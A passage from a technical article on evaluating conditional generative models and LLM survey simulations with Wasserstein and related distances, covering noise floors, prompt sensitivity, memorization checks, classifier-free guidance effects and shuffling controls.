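In another test, Kolluri and colleagues trained a model on some conditions of an experiment and predicted the others. The model scored 0.063, below the floor of 0.090, and they conclude that it matches people as closely as another sample would. But their floor compares resampled answers with the original sample. An independent sample of the same size would score about 1.4 times as much, or 0.13, because both samples would have their own errors. The model's score is about half that, so it needs another explanation. The predicted answers may vary too little,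 which lowers the distance when samples are small, or the model may have learned about particular participants from their answers under other conditions.

### Which distribution is the model's?

A tester can obtain a language model's answer distribution in at least three ways:

- Read the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer letters, and rescale them to add up to one.
- Let the model answer many times, and count the answers.
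- Ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

A model's first-token probabilities and its written answers can give quite different distributions. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) warns that the first-token probabilities may not match the answer the model then writes, for example when it starts with "My answer is". Some models do not provide usable probabilities. When da Silva and colleagues requested the 20 most likely first tokens from GPT-5.6 Terra with its reasoning turned on, none was a valid answer.

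Sampling depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely answers. At a temperature of 0.7, a common choice in these studies, the software raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to sum to 1. A model with the correct probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would then choose the four answers with shares of about 0.06, 0.17, 0.31 and 0.46. Its normalized W1 would be 0.05 instead of 0, however many answers the tester collected.

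Language models often match survey results best when asked for percentages. On the GSS, *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found a Jensen-Shannon divergence from human answers of 0.011 to 0.023 when models stated a whole distribution, against 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe earlier work by Nicole Meister and colleagues, in which models could describe the distribution of a group's opinions accurately but often failed to sample from it. A good score for stated percentages is useful for forecasting a poll, but it does not show that simulated respondents would answer in those proportions.

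### Sensitivity to wording and software

The way a prompt describes the group can matter as much as the choice of model. On OpinionQA, Suh and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B the same group information in three formats. The Wasserstein distance was 0.138 when the information appeared as the answer to an earlier survey question, 0.143 when it was a first-person statement, and 0.209 when it was an instruction to answer as a member of the group. The last result is worse than that of a uniform guess, and the gap between the best and worst formats is larger than the gain from fine-tuning. Santurkar and colleagues changed the prompt template and the order of the answers, and their main conclusions held.

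Results can change even when the prompt stays the same. Da Silva and colleagues repeated an earlier study of the model Mixtral-8x7B with the original prompts, but with compressed weights and different software. When they sampled answers, the average W1 fell by 0.135 on the trust question and rose by 0.052 on the religious attendance question. A single score therefore depends on the model, prompt and software together, and testers should report the range over several reasonable prompts.

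### Answers without an order

For a question such as "Which party would you vote for?", the numbering of the answers is arbitrary, so W1 is too. Model B in the first example scores 0.9 before normalization because its misplaced answers are at opposite ends of the list. Listing those two answers next to each other would reduce the score to 0.3. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) classifies only 59.3% of the questions in GlobalOpinionQA, an international collection, as ordered, so it uses a Jensen-Shannon distance as its main measure and W1 as a check.

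*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) uses W1 for ordered questions and total variation for the rest. Many ordered questions include an option that does not fit the scale. Santurkar and colleagues compare refusals separately and place a final option such as "about the same" at the average position of the other answers.

Even when the answers have a clear order, numbering them 1, 2, 3 and so on assumes equal steps between them. On the religious attendance question, the step from "once a week" to "once a month" counts the same as the step from "once a year" to "less often". A tester who disagrees can assign the answers other numbers, and should then multiply each term of the sum by the gap between neighbouring answers.

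### How one person's answers fit together

All these scores treat each question separately, so they don't measure how one person's answers are related. Suppose half of a group supports two policies and the other half opposes both. A model that chooses each answer independently, with equal probability, has a W1 of zero on both questions. But half of its simulated respondents support one policy and oppose the other, which nobody in the group does. If the distance between two pairs of answers is the number of answers that differ, the W1 between the model's pairs and the group's is 0.5.

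Williams and colleagues compared two versions of Phi-3, a small language model, on the World Values Survey. For each of ten groups, one version received a prompt describing the group, and the other was fine-tuned on Reddit posts from forums for that group. Compared question by question, the fine-tuned version's answers were closer to the human answers for eight of the ten groups.

They then calculated how strongly the ten groups' average answers were correlated for every pair of questions, and compared the pattern of these correlations with the pattern in the human data. The agreement was 0.158 for the prompted version and 0.090 for the fine-tuned one, so the ranking reversed. Two random halves of the human data agreed at 0.999, so sampling error in the survey does not explain the low values.

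These correlations describe differences between groups. They cannot show whether one simulated person gives a coherent set of answers, because Williams and colleagues sampled every answer independently. Testing that requires the model to complete the whole questionnaire as one respondent, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The output then has one dimension for each of the 193 questions in their study, and the noise floor becomes a serious problem again. Comparing two questions at a time keeps the dimension at two but can miss patterns that involve three or more questions.

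## Does a small distance show that the conditioning was learned?

A small per-condition distance, even one estimated accurately, does not by itself show that the conditioning was learned. The average over conditions could be small despite large errors at some of them, and the generator could have copied its training data. A large distance can also mislead, because settings that users choose after training change the outputs.

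### Errors at rare conditions

A generator that is perfect for 99% of conditions and off by 10 units for the other 1% has an average W1 of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, the same as one that is off by 0.1 everywhere. The average only limits how common large errors can be. If it is 0.1, at most 10% of conditions can have a W1 of 1 or more, and at most 1% can have a W1 of 10 or more.

Averaging squared W2 separates these two generators. If every error is a constant shift, the mean squared W2 is 1 for the generator with the rare failure and 0.01 for the other. Listing the worst conditions is more direct, but the tester should check them again on fresh samples, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. The test set also has to include the bad conditions. A random selection of 100 conditions misses all of them 37% of the time, and one of 300 misses them all 5% of the time.

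Weighting by frequency can also be wrong for the intended use. For synthetic training data, Abeykoon and colleagues prove a bound that weights each class by its share of the real records. The rarest class in their forest-cover data makes up 0.47% of the records, so an error of 10 units there adds only 0.047 to the average. The bound assumes the generated records have the same mix of classes as the real ones. But people generate such records mainly to add examples of rare classes, and errors in those classes then matter more than their weight in the bound.

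### From the average to a single condition

A small average says more if nearby conditions have similar distributions, because a large error at one condition then implies errors at its neighbours. Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl (2023), in *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust*, turn this idea into a bound for a single condition c. They assume the following:

- Near c, the reference conditional changes gradually, by at most C in W1 per unit of change in the condition.
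- The generator also changes gradually. For any fixed noise, its output moves by at most L per unit of change in the condition.
- The conditions have a density that is positive at c and has a bounded slope.
- The average per-condition W1 is at most ε, with ε no larger than 1.

The distance at c then satisfies

$$W_1\big(P(x|c),\,Q(x|c)\big)\le A\,\varepsilon^{1/(q+1)}$$

where q is the number of condition variables and A depends on L, C and the density of conditions. The proof draws a small ball around c. Some condition in the ball must have a W1 of at most ε divided by the ball's probability, or the overall average would exceed ε. Moving from that condition to c changes the distance by at most L + C times the radius. A larger ball has more probability but allows more change, and the best compromise gives the exponent 1/(q + 1).

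For example, let c be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose the error at c = 0.5 is 10. If the error can change by at most L + C per unit of c, the region under its graph contains a triangle of height 10 and base 20/(L + C). The area of this triangle, 100/(L + C), cannot exceed the average error. If the average is 0.1, L + C must be at least 1,000, a rate of 10 units per hundredth of the range. With the same average and an L + C of 10, the error at c = 0.5 cannot exceed 1.

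The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of condition variables grows. Halving the bound requires the average error to fall by a factor of 4 with one variable and 2,048 with ten. The bound is also weaker where conditions are rare, and it does not cover class labels, because they do not vary continuously. Testers seldom know L or C, although Altekrüger and colleagues show that C is finite in common measurement problems with Gaussian noise. The theorem starts from the per-condition average, so a small joint distance is not enough to apply it.

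### Copying the training data

If the references are the training data, a generator that stores every training pair and returns the recorded output has a distance of zero. A perfect generator scores worse, because its distance includes the noise floor. The references must therefore come from data not used for training. Records of the same person or event should stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise a generator could score well by copying near-duplicates from the training data.

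Held-out references do not always reveal that a generator is copying its training data. When the condition is a label such as "cat", the stored cat photographs that a copying generator outputs are real samples from P(x|c). As long as it doesn't repeat any, its expected distance from new cat photographs is the same as a perfect generator's. When the condition is continuous, the tester can also hold out conditions. A copying generator then has to reuse the output of a similar training condition, which gives a large error only if P(x|c) differs noticeably between the two conditions.

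Comparing each output with its nearest training record is a more direct check. Dahal and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *A Conditional-Distribution Framework for Validating Synthetic Multivariate Data*, did this for synthetic influenza B sequences. They also used a model fitted to separate real data to score how well each value in a record fits the others. One generator scored 0.9876, almost the same as the real data's 0.9874, but its sequences matched their nearest real sequence at 99.3% of positions on average. Another scored slightly lower, at 0.9804, with only 61% of positions matching.

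Influenza sequences vary little. Even a baseline that drew each position independently matched its nearest real sequence at 94.9% of positions. Dahal and Chattopadhyay conclude that the closely matching generator nearly reproduces the recorded sequences, but they don't compare it with how closely a new real sequence matches the recorded ones. A perfect generator's outputs should be about as close to the training data as held-out real outputs are, so only outputs that are clearly closer indicate copying.

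### New combinations of conditions

Sometimes users request a combination of attributes for which there are no real outputs. Suppose local trains average 4 minutes late on weekends and 14 on weekdays, express trains average 6 on weekends, and no express has yet run on a weekday. The missing average is 16 if weekdays add ten minutes to any delay, and 21 if they multiply it by 3.5. Two generators, each following a different one of these rules, could have identical distances on every recorded combination and still produce average delays five minutes apart on the new one.

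*Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift* states the general result that, without assumptions linking recorded and unrecorded combinations, the data do not determine the distribution for a new combination. The paper proposes a score for individual outputs that uses only the training data. It measures how close an output is to real data in general, and whether the output is closer to the average for each requested attribute than to the averages for the alternatives. To separate the attributes, the data must include a baseline combination and every combination that differs from it in exactly one attribute.

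One test used photographs of faces with four yes-or-no attributes, such as smiling and eyeglasses. The generators trained on only five of the 16 combinations, and real photographs of the other 11 served as references. Keeping only the 55% to 59% of outputs that passed the score's threshold reduced the excess kernel distance from real photographs by 39% to 44%. But the score is computed for each output separately, so it cannot detect a generator that produces the same plausible face for every request.

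Hiding known combinations during training, as in this test, is the closest substitute for a real test on new ones. For microscope images of cells, the paper measured how much farther generated cells lay from the average real cell for the same condition than real cells usually do. With one generator, this extra distance was 0.11 standard deviations for combinations in the training data and 0.71 for unseen ones, so testing only on familiar combinations would have greatly overstated how well it handled new ones.

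### Guidance changes the target

Most image generators use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the condition while the model generates an output. At each step, the network predicts a velocity v(c) with the condition and a velocity v(∅) without it. The solver then follows

$$v(\varnothing)+w\,\big[v(c)-v(\varnothing)\big]$$

where w is the guidance strength. At w = 1 this is ordinary conditional generation. Larger values usually give clearer images that match the condition better, at the cost of variety. A perfectly trained network therefore has a positive distance to P(x|c) when users run it with strong guidance.

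*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves, using examples with known distributions and perfect networks, that guidance does not generally sample from a density proportional to P(x|c)P(c|x)^(w−1), as is commonly believed. That density would favour outputs that clearly belong to c. Suppose the outputs of class c are uniform between 1 and 2, and those of the only other class are uniform between −2 and −1. Every output between 1 and 2 certainly belongs to c, so P(c|x) is 1 there and the supposed density is just P(x|c). But strong guidance pushes nearly all outputs towards 2, the edge farthest from the other class. Every output still belongs to c, but the W1 distance from P(x|c) approaches 0.5.

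*Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) derives a general formula for the guided distribution. The formula multiplies the conditional density by a correction that accumulates, with weight w − 1, along the path from noise to output.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) exactly solves a case with two peaks. The true conditional distribution has normal peaks at −3 and 3, each with standard deviation 1, and the network without the condition produces a standard normal. According to the paper's formula, a guidance strength of 3 moves the means of the peaks to about −8 and 8, which makes W1 about 5. At a strength of 10, the means are near −27 and 27.

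The effect may be smaller in high dimensions. *Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) finds that guidance of any strength reproduces the target distribution as the number of dimensions goes to infinity. In finite dimensions, guidance overshoots the mean and reduces the variance.

As with solver settings, the tester should use the guidance strength that users will use to assess what users will receive, and w = 1 to assess what the network learned. If the per-condition distance is small at w = 1 and large at w = 3, the network has learned the conditioning and guidance accounts for the difference.

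### Distance and usefulness

Even at the right settings, the distance may not reflect the errors that matter to the user. Suppose trains are always 4 minutes late, except that one in a thousand is 64 minutes late. A generator that always outputs 4 minutes has a W1 of only 0.06, but it is useless for planning around severe delays. Another generator that adds one minute to every delay has a W1 of 1, but subtracting a minute from its outputs corrects them completely. Eguchi recommends supplementing distances with the frequencies of rare events and comparisons of the upper quantiles.

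Abeykoon and colleagues found little relation between distance and usefulness when they added generated records to classifiers' training data. On credit-card records, replacing one GAN with another reduced W1 from about 27,400 to 3,700, but the classifiers' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, hardly changed (0.675 and 0.674 at an augmentation strength of 0.5). On the forest-cover data, the GAN with the lower W1 gave slightly lower F1 scores at every augmentation strength. They report no significant difference, but their test used only three pairs, one for each random seed, so it could not give a two-sided p-value below 0.25.

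### Classifiers as a check on the condition

A classifier trained to predict the condition from real outputs can reveal a generator that ignores or confuses its conditions, such as the GAN with 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10. High accuracy is weaker evidence that the conditioning was learned, because a generator that always returns one typical example of each class can score 100%. The right target is the classifier's accuracy on held-out real outputs, which is below 100% when classes overlap. A generator that exceeds this target may be producing only the clearest examples.

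Guidance makes such excess accuracy likely. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a proof that, for mixtures of Gaussians, guidance never lowers the classifier's confidence in the requested class or increases the variety of the outputs. Peng and Ma (2026), in *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching*, show that confidence can keep rising as an output moves away from all real data. In their example, the classes are clusters around a circle. As an output moves outward from a cluster, the classifier's confidence approaches 100% while the density of real data falls to zero.

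Reversing the roles makes the check sensitive to variety. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, trained classifiers only on generated ImageNet pictures and tested them on real photographs:

| Training images | FID | Correct class ranked first | Correct class in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.47 | 73.1% | 91.5% |
| BigGAN-deep | 11.78 | 42.7% | 65.9% |
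| VQ-VAE-2 | 38.05 | 54.8% | 77.6% |

BigGAN-deep has a much better FID than VQ-VAE-2, but its images are much worse for training a classifier. Breaking down the results by class also revealed previously unreported failures. BigGAN-deep did worst on hot-air balloons and paddlewheels, but for six classes its images were slightly better training data than real photographs.

This test also misses some failures. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator that memorizes its training set passes, as it does on FID. A generator that mixes correct images with pure noise can also pass, because the noise need not affect how the classifier labels real photographs. The test measures whether the outputs contain enough information to predict c from x, which is easier than reproducing the whole distribution of x given c.

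### Shuffling the conditions

A simple control is to randomly reassign the conditions of the generated outputs and compute the distance again. This destroys any relation between output and condition but leaves the pooled outputs unchanged. In the train example, delays are 1, 4 or 7 minutes on weekends and 11, 14 or 17 minutes on weekdays, and the classifier assigns delays under nine minutes to the weekend. The per-condition squared W2 changes as follows.

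| Generator | Classifier accuracy | Distance | Distance after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0 | 36 |
| Always 4 on weekends, 14 on weekdays | 100% | 6 | 36 |
| Always 1 on weekends, 17 on weekdays | 100% | 15 | 63 |
| Ignores the class | 50% | 36 | 36 |
| Swaps the classes | 0% | 100 | 36 |

If shuffling doesn't change the score, either the generator ignores the condition or the distance cannot detect the relation. To distinguish these cases, one can shuffle the references' conditions and compare the result with the original references. This second shuffle doesn't change a pooled distance either, so that distance cannot show whether the generator used its input. If the first shuffle improves the score, as it does for the swapped classes, the generator responds to the condition incorrectly.

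A larger rise in distance after shuffling does not mean that a generator is better. The generator that always outputs 1 or 17 exaggerates the difference between the classes, much as strong guidance does, and its distance rises by 48, compared with 36 for the perfect generator.

A control of this kind also shows how much of a score's range is meaningful. Dahal and Chattopadhyay test generators on records from the General Social Survey and include a baseline that draws every variable independently, which removes all relations between variables. The baseline scores 0.757 on fit and real data score 0.800. The generator CTGAN scores 0.763, which is 95% of the real data's score but only about 14% of the way from the baseline to the real data.

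When the condition has several parts, the tester can shuffle one at a time. For example, to check whether a model of survey answers uses employment status, the tester would shuffle that label only among simulated people of the same country, age and sex. The distance should rise if employment matters in the real data and the model has learned its effect. Shuffling across the whole population would also break the links between employment and the other attributes, and could create combinations that no real respondent has.
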